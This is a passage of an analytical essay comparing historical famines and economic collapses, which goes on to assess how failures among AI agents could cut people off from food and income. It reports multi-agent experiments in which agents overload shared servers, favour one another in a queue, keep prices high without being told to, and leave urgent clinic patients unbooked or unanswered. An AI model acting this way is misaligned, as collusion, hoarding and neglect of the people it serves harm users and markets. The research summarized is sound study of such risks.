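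A benefit of 45 coins for each of those households would cost the others 11.25 coins apiece. Everyone could then eat, even though the village had produced no more than before. Without a benefit, whether everyone eats depends on savings, credit and charity.

The Great Depression had elements of both villages, because incomes fell widely and millions lost their jobs. But food also became much cheaper, so a little relief or a relative's wages went further. In Bengal, the price of rice rose so far that even labourers who kept their jobs could not feed their families. GDP does not show the difference between these situations, and household income does not always show who is at risk. If African parents spent what they had left on their sons first, a girl could go without what she needed to survive while her family still had an income.

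## What made some economic failures deadly

Cuba lost a far larger share of its food supply in the early 1990s than Bengal did in 1943, yet hardly anyone in Cuba starved. The size of the loss evidently predicts the number of deaths poorly. Two extreme cases help show what else matters. The Irish famine after 1845 killed a larger share of the population than any other case considered here. The Chinese famine of 1959–1961 killed more people than any other famine on record, and it happened in a country that had abolished its grain market.

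### Ireland after 1845

Before their famine, the Irish poor lived mainly on potatoes, a monotonous but ample diet. Ó Gráda reckons that people in Bengal ate less than two-thirds as much. Then a blight, *Phytophthora infestans*, destroyed much of Ireland's potato crop in 1845 and again in 1846. Even very poor economies can often survive one bad harvest, and *Making Famine History* (Ó Gráda, 2007) suggests that there might have been no great famine if the blight had struck only once. About a million people died out of 8.5 million, a toll Ó Gráda calls "hardly inevitable" in *The great Irish famine*.

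Ireland also grew grain, and crowds in 1846–47 tried to stop merchants from taking it away. But keeping it in the country would not by itself have fed families who had always grown their own food and had no money to buy any. Exports could even help if merchants used the proceeds to import maize, which supplied more food than wheat for the same money. Before the telegraph and the bulk-carrying steamship, however, world grain markets adjusted too slowly for imports to prevent mass deaths.

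Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, so a rich state was responsible for relief. Relief began with public works, which employed 700,000 people, one in twelve of the population, at their peak in the spring of 1847, according to *Ireland's Great Famine*. The average wage was too low, many jobs did not go to the neediest, and malnourished men in poor clothing had to work outdoors in the worst months. Soup kitchens then replaced the works and fed three million people a day at their peak. Deaths seem to have fallen while the kitchens operated. But food became cheaper in the summer of 1847, and the authorities began to treat the famine as manageable.

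The workhouses that sheltered the destitute depended on local taxes, which were much easier to collect in Belfast than in the devastated west. As a result, relief money was scarcest where the most people were hungry. The authorities dissolved nearly one workhouse board in four, mainly for failing to collect enough tax. According to IrishCentral, Britain spent £8 million on famine relief, most of it as loans, compared with £69 million on the Crimean War a few years later.

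### China, 1959–1961

By the late 1950s the Chinese government controlled the production, sale and distribution of food. It had merged private farms into collectives and banned private grain storage, and villagers ate in communal kitchens. Each November, officials took a share of the harvest for the cities, for export and for reserves. Meanwhile the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize rapidly, was moving workers out of farming.

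Grain output fell by 15 percent in 1959 and by almost 16 percent more in 1960. According to official figures cited by Ó Gráda, the grain left to rural people fell by 23 percent in 1959, while the amount allocated to cities rose by 14 percent. The recorded death rate rose from 12 per 1,000 in 1958 to 25 in 1960. Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 15 million to 45 million.

Even so, the countryside as a whole kept enough to eat. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculate that each rural person had about 2,329 calories a day left after officials took their share of the 1959 harvest. They put the average need at 1,871, enough for heavy farm work and for children to be healthy. People must therefore have starved because some places kept far less than others.

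Meng and colleagues blame the way the government set its quotas. It fixed each region's quota in advance, using past harvests to predict the next one, and took a larger share from productive regions. An invented example with two regions of equal population shows the danger. The figures are kilograms of grain per person.

| | Fertile region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 200 |
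| Quota fixed in advance | 110 | 10 |
| Left for villagers if the forecast is right | 190 | 190 |
| Actual harvest, 15 percent lower | 255 | 170 |
| Left for villagers after the quota | 145 | 160 |

The fertile region grows more grain but its people end up with less, because the same percentage shortfall is a larger quantity there and the quota does not change. False harvest reports make this worse. If local officials had exaggerated the previous harvest by 10 percent, so that planners expected 330 kilograms from the fertile region instead of 300, the quota would rise to 140 kilograms and villagers would be left with 115, a fifth less than they would have had without the exaggeration.

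Meng and colleagues found that Chinese provinces with more productive farming had higher death rates, but only in the famine years. Because the harvest reports were unreliable, they estimated production from weather, land and population. They attribute 32 to 43 percent of the deaths to the rigid quotas. They left Sichuan, one of the two worst-hit provinces, out of their main sample, but report that a fuller sample gives the same results. Ó Gráda puts more weight on poverty and bad weather, and found that income and crop losses alone account for about two-fifths of the variation in excess mortality between provinces.

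The government was also slow to correct its mistake. In July 1959 its leaders ignored evidence of the coming disaster and turned on the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had brought it to them. They went on exporting grain and did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, by which time a large proportion of the victims had already died. In 1961 they sent large amounts of grain to the villages and began importing more than they exported.

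### Whether decentralization is the danger

Before the Chinese famine, central planning had removed the kind of panic buying that raised prices in Bangladesh, but it had also removed most of the ways a family could relieve its own hunger. Villagers could not legally store food privately or buy it from a region with a surplus, and the government tried to stop them from leaving, though many left anyway. In Anhui province, where 69 of every 1,000 people died in 1960, migration figures suggest that another 55 moved away. A mistaken quota therefore affected everyone it covered, and only the government that had set it could correct it.

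An economic failure can kill millions even when decisions are centralized. Meng and colleagues report that over 60 percent of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in non-market economies. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems of how often planned economies have famines, because China alone accounts for between a fifth and nearly two-thirds of the roughly 70 million deaths, depending on the estimate.

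Markets are not safe either. Traders in Bangladesh reacted within days to news of a bad harvest that never happened, while Chinese planners hardly reacted to a real one. In both countries, hungry people could not make those who held the grain release it.

China's famine had a small emergent element, since many local officials exaggerated their harvests without any of them planning a famine. The central leadership later blamed these officials, which suited its own interests. But the famine doesn't count as a product of dispersed decisions, because the leadership set the quotas and could have cut them.

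### The cases compared

Of these cases, Ireland lost the largest share of its population, 1 million of 8.5 million people, or 12 percent. Bengal lost 2.1 to 3 million of 60 million (3.5 to 5 percent), and China lost 15 to 45 million of about 650 million (2.3 to 6.9 percent). In Bangladesh, which had about 73 million people, the toll was 0.5 million (0.7 percent) according to Ó Gráda and 1.5 million (2.1 percent) according to Alamgir. Russia's 1 million deaths above the level before the anti-alcohol campaign were 0.7 percent of its 148 million people, and Poland's 30,000 were 0.08 percent of 38 million.

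| Case | Deaths | Share (%) | Duration | Trigger | Dispersed decisions | Government decisions | Protection for those who lost income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 1 million | 12 | 6 years | Potato blight | Grain went to those who could pay | Inadequate relief | Public works, soup, workhouses |
| Bengal | 2.1–3 million | 3.5–5 | 2½ years | War inflation, poor harvest | Bidding for rice, holding it back | Printing money, export bans, refusing ships | Cheap rice for Calcutta's workers, late relief elsewhere |
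| China | 15–45 million | 2.3–6.9 | 3 years | Great Leap Forward, poor harvests | False harvest reports | Quotas, exports | Almost none until mid-1960 |
| Bangladesh | 0.5–1.5 million | 0.7–2.1 | 2 years | Floods, fear of a bad crop | Holding rice back, panic buying | US aid delayed, rations kept for towns | Relief kitchens from September |
| Russia | About 1 million | 0.7 | 5 years at first | Soviet collapse, cheap vodka | Unpaid wages, closed services, drinking | Rapid reform, weak policing | Little |
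| Poland | 30,000 | 0.08 | 2 years | Market reform, recession | Layoffs | Rapid reform | Labour programmes, health spending |
| Cuba | No total; modest rise among the old | – | 4 years | Loss of Soviet trade | Few | Rationing | Ration book, free clinics |
| United States, 1929–33 | Death rate fell | – | 4 years | Slump, bank failures | Layoffs, bank runs | Disputed | Cheaper food, some relief |

The percentages understate how dangerous these events were for the people most exposed to them. Sichuan and Anhui had a sixth of China's population but nearly half of the deaths. Even if the national death toll was only 15 million, about 7 percent of the people in those two provinces died.

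### Little to spare, and nowhere else to turn

A household that spends most of its income on food has little else to cut. Let s be the share of income it spends on food, and let r be the fraction that remains of its income, measured in the amount of food it would buy. If the household gives up everything else, the most it can buy, as a fraction of what it ate before, is

r / s

For a labourer in Birbhum, r was 0.24 in May 1943. If his family had been spending 70 percent of its income on food, it could now buy only 0.24 / 0.7 ≈ 0.34, or about a third, of the food it used to. A family that had spent half its income on food could buy just under half. A family that had spent 10 percent could still buy all the food it used to and have more than half of its reduced income left. The same fall in income is a disaster for a household if s, the share of income it had spent on food, is above r, and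 a severe loss of comfort if s is below r.

How much a person can cut back also depends on how much they were eating before. Cubans had been eating plenty, so losing over a third of their food still left them about 1,860 calories a day. A Bengali who had been living on 2,000 calories a day and could afford only a third of that would have had under 700.

Relying on a single source for necessities can be deadly if that source fails, because people then have no time to develop another. The Irish poor had been eating well, but they got nearly all their food from the potato and had little money to buy anything else when the crop failed. In Russia's factory towns, one employer could provide a family's wages, clinic and nursery, so all three could fail together. In a Chinese village, the communal kitchen was often the only lawful source of food. Cubans also depended heavily on their ration, but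 it kept most of them alive.

Living close to subsistence helps explain the famines and the infant deaths in Africa's recessions. It doesn't explain most of Russia's deaths, because few people there starved.

### Unequal losses and late relief

Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, warns that even a 10 percent fall in national output can kill people if most of the loss falls on the unemployed. A boom can be just as dangerous. Bengal's wartime boom endangered farm labourers, who would have been safer if everyone's income had stayed low.

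In Ireland, the food supply fell so far that sharing the remaining food evenly would still have meant severe hunger, so a famine does not require an unequal loss. Ó Gráda also warns against overemphasizing distribution in general. He finds few if any famines without some fall in the food supply, and argues that if a famine were only a matter of distribution, it should be possible to identify who ended up with the missing food. This is partly possible for China, where the cities' allocation rose as the villages' fell.

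The clearest difference between the deadly cases and the others was relief. Cuba's rations and Bangladesh's 1984 rice imports came in time. In Bengal and China, large-scale help came after people had been starving for months, and Ireland's most effective programme was temporary. Sen argues that governments can prevent famine by replacing lost incomes, for instance through public employment, but Ireland's public works show that these jobs must pay enough to feed a family.

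This reasoning risks being circular, because historians tend to call relief late when many people have died. Comparing what governments had in place before the crisis is more informative. By that standard, Bangladesh in 1984 and Cuba were better prepared than Bangladesh in 1974 or Bengal. But nobody can say how much each condition contributes, because there are so few cases and all of them are well known for being extreme.

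### Whether democracy and a free press prevent famine

Sen argues that politics explains why some governments provide timely relief and others do not. He writes that "no substantial famine has ever occurred in any independent and democratic country" with a relatively free press. The government learns from newspapers that people are starving, and elections give it a reason to care. China had neither a free press nor democratic elections, and Sen argues that this is why its government did not correct its policies for three years while millions died.

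The Bengal famine partly supports his argument. Wartime censors suppressed the details of the October 1942 cyclone, and its full scale became public only in January. Ó Gráda reports that the *Statesman*, Calcutta's most influential English-language newspaper, for months supported the official line on hoarding. In August 1943 it began to publish photographs of the starving, which made headlines around the world. The publicity had little effect on the war cabinet, which Bengalis could not vote out and which still refused in September to divert ships for grain.

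Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, tested the mechanism in sixteen Indian states from 1958 to 1992. They asked whether state governments distributed more food after a bad harvest if more people read newspapers. Their model is

g = a + b + δs + φz + γ(s × z)

where g is the food that the government distributes per person, a and b allow for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year, s is food production and z is newspaper circulation. Sen's argument concerns γ, which measures whether the response to a change in production depends on circulation.

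When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed 1 percent more food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28 percent more. Newspapers in local languages accounted for the effect, not those in English or Hindi. This makes sense if poor voters read about local disasters in their own language. The language difference and the finding that richer states did not give more relief both make it less likely that circulation merely reflects general development. Governments also distributed about 15 percent more food in election years and the years before them.

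These responses to ordinary bad harvests are small. If a state's public system supplied a tenth of its food, a 2.28 percent increase in public distribution would add about 0.2 percent to the total. That can still save lives if it reaches the right people, but Besley and Burgess measured relief rather than deaths.

India also supplies the most troublesome counterexample. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) reports that registered deaths in the state of Bihar exceeded the normal level by 1 per 1,000 people in 1966 and 3.5 per 1,000 in 1967. In a population of about 50 million, that is 50,000 extra deaths in the first year and 175,000 in the second. Other demographers think the death registers were too poor to prove or rule out substantial famine mortality. The political record is clearer. The state government refused to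 declare a famine before an election, and one was declared only by the government that replaced it. The national government at first refused to help, and most of the grain eventually came from the United States. The election seems to have delayed relief, the opposite of what Sen's mechanism predicts.

Plümper and Neumayer explain this by the votes a government could gain or lose by providing relief. People who are not hungry have to pay for relief through taxes or higher food prices, so if the victims are a small minority, even an elected government may lose more support by helping them than by doing nothing. Foreign food aid makes this less likely because it costs other voters little. In data on 130 countries from 1972 to 2000, they found that famine deaths could occur in democracies but were likely to be lower, and lower still when many people were affected and plenty of aid was available.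 *Food Aid Shocks and Food Insecurity* reports that when aid suddenly falls, democratic leaders act to protect food security and authoritarian leaders do not.

Alex de Waal compared famines with countries' scores for freedom of expression in the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025). Very few famines occurred in countries with above-average scores, and he concludes that most famines, especially big ones, "strike in the dark". He attributes most of the exceptions to governments too weak to act or to victims from a politically unimportant minority. Those explanations are plausible, but he offers them after the fact, and one is doubtful. He says the 1973 Maharashtra famine came as India was descending into emergency rule, but the emergency began only in 1975. Ó Gráda cites an estimate of 130,000 deaths in Maharashtra, while Sen lists India in 1973 among the successes.

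Sen's rule therefore holds best as a claim about the size of famines. No democracy with a free press has let millions of its own voters starve, but tens of thousands of people, perhaps more, may have died in democratic India. Sen extends the rule to economic and social disasters in general, but it is much weaker there. Russia had contested elections and a lively press in the early 1990s, yet deaths rose by hundreds of thousands a year. Ministers have to answer for photographs of starving crowds, but a middle-aged man's heart attack looks like any other, even when an economic crisis contributed to it. India has similarly failed to prevent less visible deaths. Ó Gráda describes research by Dan Banik on Kalahandi, a poor district of Orissa, where newspapers reported starvation deaths and there was no famine, but many people went on dying of malnutrition.

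## How failures among AI agents could cut people off from food and income

The evidence that AI agents could cause a deadly economic failure consists of economic models, scenarios and small experiments. The past cases suggest four mechanisms to look for in this evidence. People's work could lose value until their wages no longer buy enough food. Firms and agents with growing incomes could outbid people for land and energy. Agents that buy food could hoard it at the same time. Services that people depend on could also stop together, as happened with the services that Russia's factories provided.

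*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, and agents with different goals may come into conflict. Agents that are supposed to compete may collude instead, for example by keeping prices high. Seven conditions make such failures more likely, including private information, feedback loops and networks in which many similar systems fail in the same way. Hoarding and the loss of services fit this scheme well, but falling wages and outbidding fit poorly because agents could cause them while doing exactly what their owners wanted.

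### Wages that buy less food

Most people live mainly by selling their work, and lower wages reduce the food they can buy just as higher food prices do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy step by step, without any AI system seizing power. Labour has received about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and workers moved to others, but AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better than people. Without unprecedented redistribution, households would then lose their main source of income.

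Wages might rise before they collapse. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow early in automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) describes a similar turning point, when firms stop using AI to make workers more productive and start using it to replace them. If that is right, rising wages today would be little help in predicting later wages.

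*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that human wages tend to zero as the stock of AI capital grows without limit. This doesn't follow from the standard form of the equation economists use for such models, which combines labour L and AI capital K into output Y:

Y = (aL^ρ + bK^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ is at most 1, and a higher ρ means that AI can replace workers more easily. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which works out as

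w = a(Y/L)^(1−ρ)

More AI capital raises Y, so the wage rises, or stays the same if ρ is exactly 1. Wages can fall only if something else changes, most likely a, which shrinks as machines learn to do tasks that only people could do before. With ρ = 0.5, a fourfold rise in output per worker doubles the wage if a stays the same, but halves it if a falls by three-quarters. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI takes over tasks faster than it raises output.

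A fall in wages would cause hunger only if food prices did not fall as fast and people had no savings, property or benefits to live on. It would also have to affect people who spend much of their income on food, such as landless farm labourers, whose work is probably among the harder kinds for a software agent to do.

There is no sign of a worldwide crisis in food prices so far. The price index of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) averaged 132.0 in November 2026, 5.4 percent higher than a year earlier but 17.6 percent below its March 2022 peak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (2026). At these prices, someone whose pay had not changed could buy about 5 percent less food than the year before. For labourers in Birbhum in May 1943, the drop in how much food they could buy was 76 percent. But the index covers international commodity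 prices, not wages or shop prices, so it would not show a collapse in one region's wages.

### Being outbid for land and energy

People can also go hungry while their wages hold steady, if others have more to spend. In Bengal, soldiers and war workers with new incomes helped bid up the price of rice. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could similarly outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy produces more than ever. Firms might also stop maintaining the supply chains that feed people, because serving AI-run businesses would pay better. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which people stay well off but gradually lose influence over what the economy produces.

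The comparison with Bengal has an important weakness. War workers competed for rice itself, whereas data centres compete only for some of the things that farmers need, so their effect on food prices is diluted. Suppose that energy, in the form of fuel and fertilizer, makes up 30 percent of the cost of growing and delivering grain. If energy costs double and farmers pass on the whole increase, grain becomes 30 percent more expensive. For grain to rise fivefold, as rice did in Calcutta, energy costs would have to rise about fourteenfold. Competition for land is more worrying in principle, because building on a field removes its whole crop, but displacing a large share of the world's farmland would take an enormous amount of building.

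Smaller price rises can still hurt people with nothing to spare. FAO (2026) reported in its November release that high fertilizer and fuel costs were affecting farmers' decisions about planting wheat. Expensive energy, whatever the cause, can therefore reduce a later harvest as well as raise today's costs.

Power stations and data centres take years to build, so governments should have more warning than Bengal's government had. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would act on it. They argue that a state that lives on taxes from AI profits, and no longer needs its citizens' labour, has less reason to look after them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of this kind, which assume that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption matters here because mass hunger would probably bring unrest and lost sales,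 and either could slow the investment that was causing it. Nobody has observed AI firms pricing people out of food, and the argument that they could is conjecture.

### Buying agents that make the same mistake

Of these routes, hoarding has the most experimental evidence. In Bangladesh in 1974, people held back rice because they expected a bad harvest that never came. AI agents buying grain for mills, shops and households could do the same if their forecasts were wrong in the same direction.

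A little statistics shows why similarity matters so much. Suppose n agents each forecast the price of rice with a typical error of σ, and c is the correlation between any two agents' errors. The typical error of their average forecast is

σ√(c + (1 − c)/n)

If 10,000 agents are each typically wrong by 20 percent and their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by 0.2 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because most of them use the same model and weather data, the average is typically wrong by about 14 percent, and adding more agents hardly helps.

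Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, expect this kind of similarity in finance because a few companies supply most of the data and the AI systems. In their account, an AI system that sees a shock as small keeps its assets or buys more at the lower price, which calms the market. If bankruptcy looks possible, it sells at once, because the first to sell gets the best price. They therefore expect fewer small disturbances but worse extreme ones, with crises that used to take days or weeks unfolding in minutes or hours.

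They propose that central banks commit in advance to step in automatically once prices fall by a set amount, because human officials may be too slow to intervene in such a crisis. Agents that expected the intervention would have no reason to bet on a deeper fall. A government could similarly commit to selling grain from public stocks whenever the price rose above a set level. Traders would believe this only if the government had enough grain, which Bangladesh's government did not in 1974.

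Agents do not always copy one another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), who gave language models a herding test that researchers had earlier run on finance professionals. Each participant had some private evidence and could see what others had chosen. The models followed their own evidence 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. However, when Hansen and Lee told the models to maximize profit, the models began to copy one another when doing so was profitable. Anyone who deploys a trading agent will presumably want it to make money, so the second result may better predict how such agents will behave.

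Simulated supply chains more closely resemble the systems that deliver food. In the Beer Game, a management exercise, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Deliveries take about two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. A small change in customer demand typically causes large swings in the orders that reach the factory. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that teams of AI agents also amplify changes in demand, though their orders vary much less than people's.

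Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, compared agents with more than 100 students who had played the same game. The best set-up cut average costs by up to 80 percent relative to the student teams. But the agents placed very different orders from one run to the next, even when customer demand was identical, and the differences grew over time and further up the chain. A fixed budget helped because it stopped an agent that had run out of stock from placing an enormous order. It would do less to restrain thousands of buyers who each ordered slightly more than usual.

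### What agents do when they share something scarce

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. In each of five rounds, every agent asked for between 2 and 8 units. If the requests added up to no more than 20, each agent got what it had asked for. If the total S was higher, an agent that had asked for x got

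x(20/S)²

An even split gives each of the five agents 4 units. If one agent asks for 8 while the others still ask for 4, it gets 5.6 and each of the others gets 2.8, so it gains by asking for more. If all five ask for 8, each gets only 2. If one agent then goes back to asking for 4 while the others still ask for 8, it gets 1.2, so no agent gains by being the first to ask for less.

Huang and colleagues tried telling the agents to put their own work first, to put the server's limit first, or to respect both without ranking them. The last two reduced the overload, but none of the three eliminated it, even though the agents saw a report of the overload after every round.

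In another test, three agents shared a queue for cheap computing time, and an agent that finished a job could move one other agent to the front. In four of six trials, the first agent used this power, each time to move the third agent ahead of the second. When the favour was free, the first and third agents tended to take turns and finish their work while the second ran out of affordable time. In a third test, three sellers set prices for identical goods. Prices rose or stayed high in four of 15 runs, although nobody had told the sellers to cooperate. These results show that such behaviour can happen, but there were too few runs to estimate how often.

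Accurate information can also lead agents to crowd together. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to send to either of two servers. Server A could take six jobs a round and server B could take two. In one version of the test, agents saw how many requests each server had received. All 16 chose A, which turned ten away. Those ten all went to B, which accepted two, and the remaining eight all went back to A.

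In a later test, server A had broken down and recovered, and nine agents still had jobs to do. When the agents ran on the model Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose A once they learned that a request to it had succeeded. A completed six jobs and B completed none, although together they could have completed eight. The agents still missed fewer deadlines with this news than without it. Giving each agent a different number, with no instruction on how to use it, spread the requests better for two of the models.

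Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated twelve rounds in which a bank's 15 depositors could withdraw their money or leave it in the bank. The bank could survive if enough of them left their money in, but it failed in 77 percent of runs. In a similar test with eight lenders, the borrower defaulted in 83 percent of runs. Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which the outcome depended on the agents' decisions, so these rates are not forecasts for real banks. The more useful result is that the bank's failure rate fell to 26 percent when depositors could form a coalition whose members promised not to withdraw. The promises worked if many agents made them early, before withdrawals began to prompt more withdrawals.

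*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios to test whether people do worse when each has a separate agent than when one agent serves them all. In some, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers' agents competed to get their code into a release before a deadline. In a third group, an agent at a fully booked clinic had to fit in an urgent patient on time and find a new appointment for the patient it displaced. The table gives results for two Claude models, with separate agents that could message one another. The clinic figures are for patients whose details arrived over several calls.

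| Shared resource | Measure | Separate agents, Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 (%) | One agent for everyone, Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30 / 12 | 64 / 32 |
| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 81 / 78 | 92 / 93 |
| Clinic calendar | Both patients booked | 70 / 45 | 85 / 60 |

In the computing scenarios, many agents in large groups did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. In the clinic, Sonnet 5 agents often offered patients a waiting list or self-care advice instead of an appointment.

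The single agent received everyone's request directly, whereas China's planners in 1959 relied on false harvest reports, so its better results don't show that central control is safer. The separate Opus 5 agents also caught up once Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on whatever they heard. They then succeeded in 95 percent of cases, against 84 percent for the single agent without those instructions.

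In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) reports that seven learning agents running varied models overloaded a shared resource more often than a simple population did when there was room for fewer than about half of them, and less often when there was more room. But Johnson gave the simple population an advantage by setting its members to request the resource at exactly the rate that matched the resource's capacity, while the learning agents had to work from past demand. The models were also tiny by current standards, though Johnson cites a test in which larger ones did even worse. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) uses a similar set-up, in which agents draw on a limited supply such as a battery.

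### How far this is from a food market

These experiments on sharing show that agents can unintentionally overload or waste a scarce resource. But none of them includes people who need food, and several further steps would have to follow before such a failure led to a famine.

Most of the experiments had no prices. The servers turned agents away by lottery or cut everyone's share by a formula. In a food market, a shortage raises the price, and people with money get the food. Experiments without incomes therefore cannot produce an entitlement failure. An agent that loses a lottery can also try again in the next round, while a labourer whose wage buys a quarter of the food it used to faces the same price the next day.

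The server tests also differ from a rice market because unused computing time can't be saved, whereas a trader can store rice from August to November. The tests therefore resemble a rush on a shop more than hoarding for a higher price. The Beer Game includes storage, but its players try to keep costs down rather than profit from a shortage.

The groups in these tests are small, usually three to a few dozen agents, and most consist of copies of one model. A real grain market would include many different models as well as human buyers, who might notice that something was wrong. It is unclear whether a mix of models would help, since Johnson found that mixing them made overload worse when the resource was scarce. The tests also leave out imports, public stocks and relief, which explain much of why Bangladesh had a famine in 1974 but avoided one in 1984.

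A more informative experiment would give some agents grain to sell and others a wage to live on, let both store grain between harvests, and show them an exaggerated report of flood damage. Researchers could then measure how many of the simulated labourers were still able to buy enough food, and whether that number changed when all the traders used the same model.

### Services that stop together

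Families in Russia's factory towns depended on one employer for everything. Few modern households do, but a household may get its pay, bank account, medical appointments and benefits from separate organizations that all rely on the same AI system.

If three services each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are unrelated, all three will fail in the same month about once in a million months. If all three instead depend on one system that has a 1 percent chance of failing each month, they will fail together about once in a hundred months. Each service looks equally reliable in both cases, so a regulator who inspected them one at a time would miss the difference.

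*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes two hypothetical scenarios. In one, AI agents trade and manage electricity, and herding or collusion among them destabilizes the market. In the worst case, a mistake blacks out a large area and stops normal life there. In the other, social welfare agents exchange information about people and gradually develop an unofficial scoring system that nobody designed. A low score could cut a person off from several kinds of help at once. These scenarios can help find weak points, but they don't measure how likely such failures are.

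The clinic experiment includes a small example of a service failing unnoticed. When patients' agents couldn't message one another, those running on GPT-5.6-terra sometimes stopped replying, and the test software then shut them down for the rest of the session. At least 63 of 1,045 simulated urgent patients called their agents back and got no answer, and none of them got an appointment in time.

Such a failure would have to last a long time to kill many people. The flash crash of 2010 was over in 36 minutes, while many Russian families went for years without the services their factories had provided. A shop whose payment system fails can usually take cash or give credit for a few days, as long as it still has staff who know how. The danger grows if organizations get rid of the people and records they would need to work by hand. Switching off a faulty system would then cause its own emergency,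 a problem that Danielsson and Uthemann raise about AI in finance. Russia is an imperfect guide to the size of the harm, because no study has isolated the deaths caused by lost services.

### How AI could make hunger less likely

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue of risks almost entirely omits the benefits, such as greater efficiency and better cooperation. These benefits could be large for food supply. Long and colleagues found their cost savings in a game, but if real agents wasted less and kept shops better supplied, food would be cheaper for everyone.

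Better harvest forecasts might have prevented much of the hoarding in Bangladesh in 1974. Traders who share a forecast also share its mistakes, but these traders' opinions were already related because they were all reacting to news of the same floods. Suppose their individual errors were typically 20 percent, with a correlation of 0.5. The market as a whole would then typically be wrong by about 14 percent. If everyone switched to one AI forecast with a typical error of 5 percent, the market's error would fall to 5 percent, even though all the traders would be wrong together. The shared forecast helps only if it stays accurate in unusual years. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that it would in finance, where AI systems have few past crises to learn from.

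AI could also help governments find people who need relief. The best survey of who had become destitute in Bengal began in 1944, after most of the starvation. A system that tracked wages and rice prices in each district could have warned officials by early 1943. But better information would not have been enough, because the war cabinet refused to divert ships even after explicit warnings.

The strongest reply to the fear of falling wages is that governments can transfer income. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. AI then doubles output to 200, but wages fall to 20 and owners receive 180. A tax of about 22 percent on the owners' income would raise the 40 units that workers had lost. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could live well on property income or a basic income paid by the state, but they doubt that people could rely on keeping that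 income once their work no longer gave them bargaining power.

If most of the profits go to companies in a few rich countries, a poor country's government cannot tax those profits to support its own labourers and may have to depend on aid, as Bangladesh's did in 1974.

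## Whether past death tolls set an upper limit

It is tempting to judge how much accidental harm AI agents could do by looking up the worst accidental harm on record. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Large unplanned failures among AI agents will resemble past economic failures.
2. The worst past economic failures did a certain amount of harm, H.
3. Therefore, failures among AI agents will do no more harm than H.

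The famines refute the argument if H is an amount of lost output, and the conclusion still doesn't follow if H is a death toll. Two million people died in Bengal, which shows that a partly emergent failure can kill that many, but not that such a failure could never kill five million. The conclusion requires assuming that no future failure will be worse than the worst so far, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion itself.

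Past death tolls have failed as an upper limit before. A famine in northern China in the 1870s killed 9 to 13 million people, according to Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013). China's famine of 1959–1961 killed more than 13 million, even by the lowest estimate.

The first step is also open to doubt. Darius and colleagues argue that systemic risks depend on the domain, and that the pattern of interactions in a financial collapse probably won't occur anywhere else. If so, rice traders may be a poor model for software agents, and the harm from agents could be smaller or larger.

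### How often records are broken

Past death tolls still provide some information about future ones. Suppose n famines have happened and another is coming, and that all n + 1 death tolls are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new one sets a record is

1/(n + 1)

*Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) explains this by imagining sticks of different lengths in random order and asking how often the longest comes last. The answer doesn't depend on how the lengths are distributed. By the same reasoning, the chance that at least one of the next k events is larger than all n past ones is k/(n + k).

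De Waal's *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines* counts 68 great famines, those that killed at least 100,000 people, since 1870. The next one would therefore have a 1 in 69 chance of being the deadliest. About four great famines have begun in each decade since 1950, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*. At that rate, 20 more would begin in the next fifty years, with a 23 percent chance that at least one would kill more people than any of the 68.

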